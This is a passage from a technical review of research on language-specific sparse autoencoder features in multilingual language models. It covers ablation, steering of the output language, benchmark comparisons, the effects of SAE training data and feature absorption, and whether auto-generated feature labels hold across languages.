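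The comparison isn't quite fair, because the same value of $\alpha$ gives a much stronger intervention with features than with neurons. For German, features and neurons did about equal damage to the target language and had about equal side effects. A better test would adjust the strength for each language until both did the same damage to the target, then compare the side effects.

Suppressing the Hindi features raised the loss by 1.13 in Hindi and 0.37 in Turkish. Perplexity rose more in Turkish, by 27.4 points compared with 20.8 in Hindi, because Turkish started at 61.50 and Hindi at 9.92. Hindi is still the least isolated of the six languages. Suppressing its features also raised the loss by 0.50 in Bulgarian and 0.46 in Thai, neither of which is a close relative of Hindi or uses its script.

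When the Spanish-specific features were ablated, Portuguese was the most affected of the other languages. This is expected, because SAE-LAPE allows a Spanish-specific feature to be somewhat active in a closely related language.

In one respect this is a harder test than directional ablation. Andrylie and colleagues subtract the same amount from text in every language, whether or not the feature is active, so the small effects on other languages don't follow almost automatically from how the features were selected. Suppressing the features shared by all 15 languages serves as a partial control. At twice the strength, this raised the loss on Portuguese by only 0.03, compared with 2.90 for the Portuguese features. The two sets may differ in size, but subtracting frequently active features evidently doesn't always do as much harm as subtracting the Portuguese ones did.

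The effect varies widely between languages. The loss rose by 1.98 in Thai but by only 0.05 in Russian, even though Russian has twice as many language-specific features as German. The effect also varies between models. Suppressing the French features at the same setting raised French perplexity by 2.5 points in Llama 3.2 1B but by about 10,000 in Gemma 2 2B, where no other language's perplexity rose by more than about 14. A small effect in one model is therefore poor evidence that a language has no important features in general.

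### Why English barely changes

Ablating the English features of Llama 3.1 8B changed the loss very little in most layers. Suppressing the English features of Llama 3.2 1B raised English perplexity from 40.09 to about 40.9, an increase in loss of 0.02.

Part of the explanation for Llama 3.1 8B is that the top English feature is barely active even on English text, so ablating it usually removes little. The rest probably has the same cause as the shortage of English-specific features, whether that is English being entangled with general concepts or the SAEs being trained mostly on English text.

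Under either explanation, the model may depend heavily on features that are active on English but that the selection rules missed. The small change in loss shows only that the selected features matter little for predicting English text. Ablating more and more of the features that are more active on English than on other languages would show whether the loss on English eventually rises substantially, and whether the loss on other languages rises with it.

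### Effects on a reasoning task

Andrylie and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 1B on XWinograd, a multilingual commonsense test in which the model has to choose which of two options an ambiguous word such as "it" refers to, so guessing gives about 50%. They suppressed each language's features at $\alpha = -0.2$, first in all layers and then only in layers 3 to 13. In the table, "own language" means the language whose features they suppressed.

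| Features suppressed | English, all layers | Own language, normal | Own language, all layers | Own language, layers 3–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.0% | 81.3% | 52.0% | 80.8% |
| French | 81.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Japanese | 51.7% | 60.0% | 51.7% | 61.2% |
| Portuguese | 51.2% | 66.2% | 51.7% | 60.5% |
| Russian | 57.7% | 59.7% | 55.6% | 59.7% |
| Chinese | 59.2% | 63.9% | 53.0% | 63.7% |

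These results look much less selective than the perplexity results. Suppressing the Japanese features in all layers reduced English accuracy from 81.3% to 51.7%, which is close to guessing. Suppressing them at half that strength had raised English perplexity by only one point. A model can apparently still predict most English words while failing to choose correctly between two similar sentences.

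The English result is especially odd because suppressing the English features barely affected perplexity but reduced English accuracy to 52%. The stronger setting may explain some of this, but Andrylie and colleagues don't account for it. Subtracting these directions in all 16 layers may also damage the model in general ways that average perplexity doesn't reflect.

Almost all of the damage disappeared when they left the first three and last two layers out of the ablation. They conclude that language-specific features affect perplexity but don't reliably affect performance on tasks, and suggest that the model has separate features for tasks. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because they don't report perplexity for the narrower ablation. Suppressing the features in layers 3 to 13 may leave both perplexity and accuracy nearly intact. Most of the non-English scores also started at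 60% to 66%, so they had little room to fall.

### Producing French and understanding it

An intervention could leave a model able to understand a language but unable to write it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* tests this by suppressing language-specific features in Gemma 3 and measuring how well the model produces, understands and translates the language.

Ablating a single French feature suppressed the model's production of French but did not impair its comprehension of French or its performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that such interventions change what the model tends to write without removing its knowledge. It also raises the question of whether interventions on neurons, and even additional training, are similarly shallow.

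This is direct evidence that ablating a language's features does not remove the language. If the model still understands French, most of what it learned about French words and grammar must still be available.

However, this result shows only that one feature matters for producing French and isn't needed for understanding it. Other features may support both abilities, so the two may not be completely separate. If they are separate, there should also be features whose removal damages the model's understanding of French but not its ability to write it.

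The feature's layer could also matter. Removing a late feature that promotes French words would affect the choice of output words after the model had mostly finished interpreting its input. Removing a feature in an early layer might have a different effect.

The choice of tokens at which researchers intervene could also matter, and it may be why Qian and Scherrer could not switch the output between sister languages.

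### What a rise in loss can establish

Deng and colleagues, Wong and colleagues, and Andrylie and colleagues all rely mainly on loss or perplexity, which can't distinguish between forgetting French and no longer expecting it. To predict the next word of a French text, the model has to expect French and also know which French word is likely. If each word belongs to only one language, the loss on a word $w$ splits into two parts:

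$$-\ln P(w) = -\ln P(\text{French}) - \ln P(w \mid \text{French}).$$

Suppose the model normally gives French a probability of 0.99, and gives the correct word a probability of 0.1 if the text continues in French. An ablation could raise the loss in either of two ways:

| | Probability of French | Probability of the word, given French | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model | 0.99 | 0.1 | 2.31 |
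| Expects another language | 0.05 | 0.1 | 5.30 |
| Has lost its knowledge of French | 0.99 | 0.005 | 5.31 |

The loss rises by about 3 both when the model stops predicting that the next word will be French but retains all its ability in the language, and when it still predicts a French word but can hardly predict which one.

The increase of 2.90 for Portuguese in Llama 3.2 1B could occur without any loss of knowledge if the probability of continuing in Portuguese fell from near certainty to about 6%. The real change may combine some loss of knowledge with a lower probability of continuing in Portuguese. But the switch from Hindi to fluent English in Verma and colleagues' neuron experiment shows that an intervention can change the output language without destroying the model's ability to write.

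If ablating a feature raises the loss, the model's predictions depend on that feature. If the rise is much larger in one language than in the others, and larger than for a comparable control, the feature contributes specifically to predicting that language. Determining whether the feature also holds knowledge of the language takes a separate test that doesn't require the model to write in it.

Researchers could use translation to test whether ablating the French features damages the model's ability to understand French or its ability to produce it. After the ablation, they could measure the loss on an English translation that follows a French sentence. Predicting the English well requires the model to understand the French but not to produce any. If this loss stayed the same while the loss on French translations of English sentences rose, the damage would be to production.

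An even simpler check is possible for a language with its own script, such as Korean. Researchers could rescale the probabilities that the ablated model assigns to Korean tokens so that they add up to 1. If the correct token then had about the same probability as in the normal model, the ablation would have lowered the overall probability of Korean without making the model worse at it. This wouldn't work as well for French, which shares many of its tokens with English and Spanish.

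## Switching the output language with feature directions

If removing a model's French features makes it worse at predicting French, adding them should make it more likely to write French. Researchers test this by steering, or adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. The result is easier to interpret than a rise in loss because anyone can check which language the text is in.

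### Steering with a difference of means

The standard steering vector doesn't need an SAE. A researcher runs text in the source and target languages through the model, averages the activations at one layer for each language, and subtracts:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{target}} - \bar{\mathbf{a}}_{\text{source}}.$$

Suppose the average activation is (6, 1) on English text and (2, 5) on French text. The vector from English to French is then (−4, 4). Adding it to an English activation of (7, 2) gives (3, 6), which is much closer to the French average. If the English and French texts are translations of each other, the vector mainly captures the difference in language.

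Deng and colleagues built vectors like this from 100 FLORES sentences per language and tried them on two tasks. In the first, the model reads a text and names its language, and the aim is to make it name a different one. In the second, the aim is to make the model continue a text in a different language from the one the text is written in.

Adding the vector to every token causes two problems. It disturbs text in languages the researcher did not mean to change, and adding it in several layers can push the activations far outside their normal range. On the naming task, plain steering got worse as the number of steered layers increased.

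### Using features as a gate

Their solution is to use language-specific features to select which tokens to steer. To steer from French to Japanese, they add the vector to a token only if the top two French features are active on it. Once the model is writing Japanese, the French features should become inactive and the steering stop.

Gated steering worked better on the naming task as the number of steered layers increased from one to three. The continuation experiment compared gated steering in three consecutive layers with plain steering in one. The table shows how often the continuation was in the intended language and, as a measure of side effects, the model's loss on text in languages other than the original one.

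| Model | Language | Success, plain | Success, gated | Loss, plain | Loss, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | French | 92.6% | 96.7% | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Chinese | 84.7% | 71.9% | 5.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Spanish | 82.2% | 96.2% | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Thai | 88.7% | 85.6% | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 77.0% | 91.2% | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Thai | 88.4% | 78.0% | 4.4 | 3.3 |
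| Llama 3.1 8B | Vietnamese | 85.0% | 94.8% | 3.6 | 4.7 |

The full comparison covers nine languages in each of the three models. Gated steering had a higher success rate in 21 of the 27 cases and a lower loss in 25. It did worse on both measures only for Thai in Gemma 2 9B. The lower success rates were all for Chinese, Arabic or Thai.

The gate seems to help, but the lower loss is less impressive than the success rates. The French features are mostly inactive on Thai text, so a French gate rarely applies the steering vector to it. Deng and colleagues also don't report the unsteered model's loss in this comparison, so it is unclear how much harm the gated steering still does.

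This method uses features only to determine when to steer. The steering vector comes from ordinary activations, so the experiment doesn't test whether adding a feature's own direction changes the output language.

### Steering with a single feature

Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, tested this directly in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 features for the residual stream. They steered from English to Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French as follows:

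1. They ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the model, and calculated how much each feature's average activation differed between English and the target language. They did this once with averages over all tokens and once with only the last token of each sentence.
2. In each layer, they took the three features with the largest differences.
3. They steered with one feature at a time, adding its direction multiplied by its average difference.
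4. They had the model continue 500 English openings, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because", and reported the best of the three features for each layer.

The added amount is the typical gap between English and the target language, so the intervention is closer to a natural change than it would be if its strength were tuned for the largest effect.

Features chosen from the last token worked better than those chosen from averages over all tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, early layers had little effect, and the best results for Spanish and French came from layers 29 to 36. Results for Chinese and Japanese varied more but were best at similar depths. The smaller model showed a similar pattern across layers, though Chou and colleagues show this only in graphs.

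To check whether the meaning survived, they used LaBSE, a model that turns sentences in different languages into comparable vectors. They scored each continuation by comparing its vector with that of its English opening, where a score of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. They gave a score of 0 to any continuation in the wrong language. As a baseline, they asked the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to "Please generate in" the target language.

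| Target | Correct language, steered | Correct language, prompted | Similarity, steered | Similarity, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.509 | 0.277 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.435 | 0.444 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.458 | 0.595 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.395 | 0.477 |

These success rates are strong evidence that one feature can change the output language. Choosing the best feature and layer after seeing the results inflates the rates slightly, but with 500 openings the effect should be only a few percentage points. Qian and Scherrer failed to switch Gemma 3 to English with a few features, but this does not contradict the finding because they edited only one token position, when generating the first new token.

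The evidence on meaning is weaker. Wrong-language outputs count as 0, so dividing each similarity by the success rate gives the average similarity for outputs in the correct language, which is 0.46 to 0.52 with steering and 0.74 to 0.78 with prompting. Some of the gap may exist because a chat model can translate or restate the opening instead of continuing it, and such an output would score very high.

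To support their claim that steering preserves meaning, Chou and colleagues point out that two unsteered English continuations of the same opening have a similarity of only 0.456. But that figure compares two continuations with each other, while the steering scores compare a continuation with its opening.

Their examples also show that a continuation can be in the right language and still be poor. After "Replication in experiments ensures", the model steered towards Chinese wrote a multiple-choice exam, including a question about wind-farm equipment. A Japanese continuation about online education used the English words "It" and "They" as the subjects of Japanese sentences.

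### Steering without a prompt

Andrylie and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B only the marker that starts a text, so no English opening set the topic or language. They generated 100 texts for each combination of language and steering strength. In every layer, they added all of the language's features, using the same formula as for suppression but with a positive $\alpha$.

GPT-4.1 judged whether the language had changed and whether the text was coherent. Increasing $\alpha$ produced more texts containing the target language, but also more that were incoherent or only partly coherent. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that reducing the strength during generation, or selecting features more carefully, might work better.

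Under the rubric, a single meaningful non-English word part counts as a change, so a mostly English text can count as a success. In one example, the Spanish features produced a request for code to display "the 5 cities con más lluvia y el 5 con menos". Mixed text like this can also count as coherent if its meaning is clear.

When steered with the German features, the model wrote a line of Python with English keywords and a German sentence inside the quotation marks. It still followed Python's rules, so the steering doesn't simply make every German-looking token more likely.

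Andrylie and colleagues also added features while the model processed existing text. At $\alpha = 0.1$, adding the Italian features raised the loss (converted from perplexity) by 2.48 on French, 1.71 on Spanish and 1.47 on Portuguese. The loss rose by only 0.16 on German and 0.02 on English, and barely changed on Italian.

General damage would not produce such an uneven pattern. The features probably made the model predict Italian words in texts that already looked somewhat Italian. At this strength, they apparently could not override an English context. The unprompted examples used values of $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.5.

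### LangFIR's translation benchmark

Wong and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of steering methods with SAE features. They tested LangFIR, their method for finding features from text in one language, on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They prompted the models to translate English sentences from three datasets (FLORES+, WikiMatrix and Tatoeba) into "a target language" without naming it, so the steering had to determine which of twelve languages the model used.

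LangFIR's steering vector is a weighted sum of the selected features' directions:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{j \in S} \bar{f}_j\,\mathbf{d}_j,$$

where $\bar{f}_j$ is feature $j$'s average activation on the target language and $S$ is the set of selected features. Wong and colleagues scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by a tuned strength, and added it to the last token at each step of the generation.

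Each method's score is its accuracy multiplied by its BLEU score. Accuracy is the share of outputs in the target language. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, from 0 to 100. Here it covers only the outputs in the target language. A method with an accuracy of 0.8 and a BLEU score of 30 would get 24. The table gives averages over all languages and datasets.

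| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Difference of means, calculated on SAE features | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Gated difference of means | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 |
| Naming the language in the prompt | 22.2 | 35.5 | 34.7 |

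LangFIR scored higher than every other steering method on all three models, but its lead was usually small. It beat the difference of means by 0.2 points on Gemma 3 1B and 2.7 on Gemma 3 4B. On Llama, the next-best method was linear discriminant analysis, which looks for the direction that best separates the target language from others. It scored 0.7 points below LangFIR, though Wong and colleagues name the difference of means as next-best.

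LangFIR's averages include some very low scores. On Llama, it scored 4.5 for Vietnamese and 2.7 for Dutch, while the best rival methods scored 21.2 and 25.0. On the other ten languages it averaged 27.3, compared with 23.2 for linear discriminant analysis. Wong and colleagues attribute the weak results to the quality of the SAEs and to tuning the settings on only four languages, which did not include Vietnamese or Dutch. Training an SAE on more multilingual text might improve its quality.

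LangFIR has the advantage of needing very little data. It worked about as well with 10 sentences in the target language as with 100. The difference of means needs text in both languages, and Wong and colleagues used parallel sentences for it. On Llama, a single LangFIR feature was enough to produce most of the effect.

LangFIR mostly worked best just past the middle of the network, at layer 17 of 26 in Gemma 3 1B, layer 19 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, and usually layer 18 of 32 in Llama. Language-specific features are most active, and ablating them does the most damage, in later layers. A vector added near the end may leave the model too few layers to produce the right words in the new language.

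The gated method did well on Llama but poorly on both Gemma models. Wong and colleagues used it in only one layer, whereas Deng and colleagues designed it for three. Wong and colleagues also used only English source texts, so the gate relied on English features, which Deng and colleagues had left out of their experiments. If those features are often inactive on English text, the gate will often fail to open, though this doesn't explain why the method worked on Llama.

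Naming the target language in the prompt beat every steering method on this benchmark. Prompting did worse when the models had to read an English passage and answer a question about it in another language, because they almost always answered in English anyway. On this task, scored by word overlap with the correct answer, LangFIR averaged 19.4 over the three models, the difference of means 18.9 and prompting 10.8. These were base models without chat training, so the result may not apply to prompting a chat model.

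### Comparison with CLaS-Bench

On CLaS-Bench, a language-steering benchmark that Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues published in 2026, a simple difference of means on residual-stream activations consistently did better than more complex methods.

The results of the two benchmarks are compatible, because LangFIR beat the difference of means only narrowly and scored lower on the question-answering task in Gemma 3 4B (20.0 against 21.7). SAE features are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good steering. On Llama, LangFIR scored 23.4, while the difference of means calculated on SAE features scored 4.7 with the same dictionaries. Selecting a few suitable features evidently matters more than using an SAE.

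### How a model normally chooses its language

Successful steering with a feature's direction shows that later layers respond to the direction by producing text in the feature's language, so the feature isn't merely active alongside that language. But it doesn't show that the model relies on the feature to choose a language without steering.

Suppose a model writes French when the sum of two signals exceeds 4. One signal is a French feature, and the other comes from an instruction to write French. When a user asks for a French translation of an English sentence, the instruction signal is 5 and the French feature is 0 until the first French word. Steering the feature up to 5 produces French without any instruction, even though the model normally chooses French through the instruction signal.

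Deng and colleagues' code-switching experiment did not establish whether a Spanish feature represents the language of the text so far or the language the model predicts will come next. If it represents the language so far, adding its direction while the model processes English text could make the model continue as if the earlier text were in Spanish.

Chou and colleagues traced what activates the features in Gemma 2 9B. In layer 29, one attention head contributed far more than any other to the Chinese feature on Chinese text, and the same head did so for the other three languages' features on text in those languages. This shows how the features become active when the model reads a language, but not what happens when it has read only English and is about to write Chinese.

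Several different methods worked, which is another reason for caution. On Llama, LangFIR, linear discriminant analysis and both the plain and gated difference of means scored between 22.2 and 23.4. Their vectors may overlap heavily, but Wong and colleagues do not report how much, so we can't tell from the scores which direction the model normally uses.

A better test would start with an ordinary English request for a French translation. Researchers could check whether the French feature activates before the first French word, then ablate it at that point. If the model then wrote in a language other than French, the feature would be part of how it normally chooses French.

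## How the results depend on the autoencoder

A claim that a feature is specific to French depends on the SAE that produced it as well as on the model, whereas a difference-of-means steering vector is computed directly from the model's activations. Two SAEs can describe the same activations differently. One might have a single feature for plural nouns in every language, while the other has separate plural features for Spanish, Russian and Hindi.

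The training text is one possible cause. Training reduces an SAE's average error, so if only one token in 10,000 is Thai, even large errors on Thai add little to that average. The SAE might learn one broad feature for all Thai text and no features for Thai grammar, but thousands of narrow features for English. Thai would then seem to have one dominant language-specific feature and English none, even if the model processed the two languages in the same way. A study of features also can't detect anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, because it is missing from the features.

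### Feature splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow features where a smaller one has a single broad feature. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, where a dictionary for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B has one feature for tokens that start with lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with uppercase "L", instead of a single feature for both.

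Features could split by language in the same way. Suppose a small dictionary has one plural feature, and a larger one has separate plural features for Latin script and Devanagari. If Hindi is the only test language written in Devanagari, a rule based on activity would classify the small dictionary's feature as shared and the Devanagari feature as Hindi-specific, even though both dictionaries come from the same model.

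In feature absorption, a general feature is inactive on some cases it should cover, because a more specific feature's direction already includes the general one. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that is active on most tokens starting with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of "starts with S" as the general feature's direction does, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S".

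The pressure for sparsity can cause an SAE to merge a concept and a word for it into one feature. Suppose the model represents the concept "airport" by the direction (1, 0) and the Thai word for airport by (0, 1), so its activation on that word is (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct this with two features, each with an activation of 1, or with a single feature that has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and an activation of 1.41. Both reconstructions are essentially exact, but the single feature lowers the number of active features from 2 to 1 and the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, so training favours it.

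The general airport feature would then be active on mentions of airports in English, Spanish and Russian text, but not on this Thai word. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use the same airport concept for Thai, and might also count the combined feature as Thai-specific. Ablating the combined feature would remove the word's meaning as well as the information that it is Thai.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open SAEs and some they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B. But they tested features for first letters, so their results don't show how often absorption affects features in different languages.

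*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, measures absorption with a probe for the general concept. It finds inputs where the general features supply less of the probe's direction than the model's activation contains. The same test could use Brinkmann and colleagues' grammar probes. If the model's activation on a Hindi noun had a large component along the plural probe's direction while the shared plural feature was inactive, a narrower feature would probably have absorbed the shared one.

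### Sparsity

In Gemma Scope, first-letter features in sparser dictionaries tend to be rarely active on tokens with the wrong letter but miss many tokens with the right one. Features in less sparse dictionaries tend to miss fewer tokens but are active on the wrong letter more often. If language features behave similarly, they will look more specific to one language in a sparse dictionary and more widely shared in a less sparse one.

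Sparsity affected the search for translation features. With the sparser Gemma 3 dictionary that Nguyen and colleagues tried first, only four features passed the consistency filter, so the search could have found at most four recurring features. The 22 they report therefore depend on the dictionary as well as the model.

The same study has evidence that the language of the training text matters less than one might expect. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained mostly on English text, but doubling one of their features improved Gemma 2's translations even in settings with no English. Such an SAE can evidently learn a direction that has the same effect in several languages.

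### Training autoencoders on 21 languages

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the training text most directly in *Multilingual Steering by Design*. They trained two sets of residual-stream SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the same architecture and training settings. One set used only English Wikipedia, and the other used equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, including Tibetan, Maltese, Hindi and Korean.

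The paper describes each set of SAEs as trained on 2.1 billion tokens, but each SAE trained for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens. A multilingual SAE therefore saw only about 6 million tokens per language. Longer training could change the comparison.

To compare the SAEs, they asked the model to translate English sentences, writing the instruction in one language and steering the output towards another. For example, they wrote the instruction in German and steered towards Arabic. The steering vector was a difference of means over all SAE features. The table shows results for the two new sets and for the open dictionaries, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Each cell gives the share of outputs in the intended language, then SpBLEU (a version of BLEU that works across scripts), then COMET.

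| Model and layer | Multilingual SAE | English-only SAE | Open SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 6 | 0.0% / 1.1 / 4.1 | 0.0% / 1.1 / 4.1 | 74.4% / 8.0 / 49.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4% / 24.8 / 73.6 | 52.2% / 24.9 / 73.2 | 45.0% / 15.7 / 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 32 | 17.1% / 15.9 / 47.4 | 13.2% / 15.8 / 46.7 | 30.4% / 16.1 / 52.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2% / 16.1 / 66.3 | 62.1% / 12.2 / 60.4 | 0.5% / 0.0 / 9.7 |
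| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0% / 22.5 / 73.3 | 60.9% / 21.0 / 71.6 | 0.1% / 0.0 / 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | 24.1% / 23.4 / 68.7 | 21.3% / 22.4 / 62.8 | 0.1% / 0.0 / 1.9 |

The table only partly supports Al Ghussin and colleagues' conclusion that multilingual SAEs consistently do better than English-only ones on both language accuracy and quality. In Llama, the multilingual SAEs gave better translations, but at layers 13 and 15 the English-only SAEs switched the language more often. In Gemma at layer 14, the two were almost equal. On a summarisation task at layer 15 of Llama, the English-only SAE switched the language 44% of the time and the multilingual one 30%.

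The new SAEs differ much more in performance from the open ones than from each other. At layer 14 of Gemma, both new SAEs beat Gemma Scope by more than 11 COMET points, while the multilingual SAE beat the English-only one by 0.4. Multilingual text can't be the main reason for the improvement over Gemma Scope, because the English-only SAE improved by nearly as much.

Steering strength may account for some of the gap. Al Ghussin and colleagues fixed it at 5 for every Llama SAE and 100 for every Gemma SAE, although activation sizes can differ between SAEs. This might be why steering with Gemma Scope switched the language in 74% of cases at layer 6, while steering with the new SAEs almost never did.

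The experiment also doesn't show which training text gives cleaner language-specific features. A difference of means over all features works as long as the dictionary as a whole can reproduce the direction between two languages, even if no single feature is specific to either language.

### Why Llama Scope failed in this test

Llama Scope almost never switched the output to the intended language. Al Ghussin and colleagues attribute this to its mostly English training text together with its design. English text alone is an unlikely cause, because their own English-only SAEs worked well in the same model.

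The dictionaries contain directions that can switch the language. With tuned steering strengths, the few Llama Scope features that Wong and colleagues selected with LangFIR worked far better than a difference of means over all features. When all features are included, those that have little to do with language seem to outweigh the useful ones.

Al Ghussin and colleagues offer another diagnosis, based on how similar the languages' vectors are. For each language, they subtract the average activation in the other languages from the average in that language. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of these vectors and put the results in a matrix with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$. Their score for shared structure, which they call multilinguality, is

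$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k},$$

and $1 - f$ is separability, their score for how distinct the languages are. Llama Scope has lower separability than the residual stream itself in every layer. They recommend steering where the two scores are about equal, which is near layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and layers 13 to 15 in Llama.

The scores don't quite measure what their names suggest. Each vector is one language's average minus the average of the other languages, so if every language has equal weight, the vectors add up to zero and can't all point the same way. Suppose three languages have averages of 0, 1 and 5 along one direction and are otherwise identical. Their vectors are −3, −1.5 and 4.5 along that direction. Because all three lie on one line, $f$ is 1 and separability is 0, even though the averages are clearly different.

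A high $f$ therefore means that the languages differ mainly along one line, and it doesn't show that they share features. In Llama Scope, a few very active features could dominate every language's vector, which would explain both the low separability and the poor result Wong and colleagues got when they used all features together. For the same reason, the scores can't show whether multilingual training creates more shared features. Testing that would require sorting the features of both new dictionaries by the same rule.

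### Reconstruction error at the last prompt token

Qian and Scherrer measured how well three open dictionaries reproduce the model's activation at the end of a translation prompt, the position where they had tried to switch the output language. Their measure is

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{h}} - \mathbf{h}\|}{\|\mathbf{h}\|},$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction. Each range covers the layers they tested.

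| | Gemma Scope 2 | Qwen-Scope | Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Features per dictionary | About 262,000 | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Active features | About 100 to 150 | 50 | 50 |
| Fidelity | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.73 | 0.26–0.55 |

A fidelity of 0.26 means that the error is 74% as long as the activation. Researchers often report error in squared length, which makes this result slightly less bad than it sounds. Since 0.74² is about 0.55, the SAE accounts for roughly 45% of the activation's squared length. At a fidelity of 0.90, it accounts for 99%.

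These errors limit what an experiment on features can show. In Gemma, removing the features that vary from sentence to sentence did much less damage than removing random ones. At layer 18 of Qwen, Qian and Scherrer found no difference between the two removals. The full vector from a successful run switched 63% of outputs to English, and after either removal it switched 29%. They attribute this to reconstruction error and do not report this test on Llama, where the error was even larger.

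It is unclear why the fidelities differ so much. The Gemma dictionaries have more features and allow at least twice as many to be active on a token. The models and training text also differ, and a list of example translations ending in a colon may be unlike most of the text the SAEs were trained on. *Qwen-Scope* includes dictionaries with 100 active features for the same Qwen model, so repeating the measurement with those would show how much the fidelity depends on sparsity.

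### Conflicting results on Llama 3.1 8B

Wong and colleagues' top Llama Scope features for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese were each active almost only on their own language. Qian and Scherrer also used Llama Scope, but they identified no language-exclusive features among the 30 top-ranked features in each layer for their translation prompts.

Token position could explain the conflict. Wong and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over whole sentences in the language. Qian and Scherrer looked only at the colon after the name of the target language, before the model had written any of the translation. A feature that is active on German words could be inactive at that colon. But the prompt also contains five example translations, so a feature that responds to the wider context could still be active.

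Qian and Scherrer favour another possible explanation, low fidelity. If the SAE misses half of the activation at the colon, it may miss the part that identifies the language. To test this, researchers would need to measure the fidelity of the same dictionaries on ordinary German or Chinese sentences. If fidelity were just as low there, it alone could not explain why Wong and colleagues found selective features.

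The two groups also judged exclusivity differently. Wong and colleagues compared average activations across five languages, while Qian and Scherrer inspected the passages that activate each feature most strongly. These approaches can disagree: a feature that Andrylie and colleagues identified as Turkish-specific is most active on verb endings in Romance languages. The two groups' sets of languages shared only English, German and Chinese.

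None of these explanations is established. A direct test would measure LangFIR's German and Chinese features at the colon in Qian and Scherrer's prompts and on each word of the translation. If the features were inactive at the colon but became active once the translation began, token position would be the likely cause.

### Whether feature labels hold in other languages

Language models write the feature labels on Neuronpedia from the passages that activate each feature most. If most of those passages are in English, a label might be accurate only for English. Karne tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* and found that features for a concept often don't activate on it in Serbian.

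The study uses 300 sentences each in English, Russian, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic. Each sentence has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, which makes 3,600 texts. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest.

Karne first measured how much the set of active features changes when the text changes. In Gemma 3 27B, the average Jaccard similarity over all layers was 0.73 when only the script changed, 0.63 when only the wording changed, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian versions of a sentence, both in Cyrillic. It was 0.39 when script, language and wording all changed.

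This order stayed the same with a dictionary 16 times as wide and with a less sparse one, so it probably reflects the model. The similarity values depend more on the setup, and the wider dictionary lowered them all. In Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope, the similarity between the two Serbian scripts was 0.48 instead of 0.73.

The gap between the two Serbian scripts grew with depth for features whose labels described content. In layer 53, these features missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence 1.35 times as often as the Latin one (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Labels from a second language model gave a ratio of 1.36.

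Small drops in activation are unlikely to cause most of the misses. In layer 31, the median active feature's activation was 1.67 times its threshold, so it would have to fall by 40% before the SAE set it to zero. Differences in how the tokenizer splits the two scripts explained only about 3% of the variation in similarity. Absorption remains a possible cause, since a narrower feature for Serbian text could be active in place of the general one, but Karne did not test which other features became active.

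The results are better evidence about the features than about their labels. When Karne repeated the analysis without removing features whose labels described form, the gap between the scripts was about the same. Karne also inspected 60 misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly fitted the passages that activate the feature most, but the missed sentence contained the labelled concept in only 58%. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active in English and Russian on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label was already a poor description of what the feature did in English, so the feature's miss on the Serbian Cyrillic version doesn't show that the label fails only in Serbian.

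### A model designed for many languages

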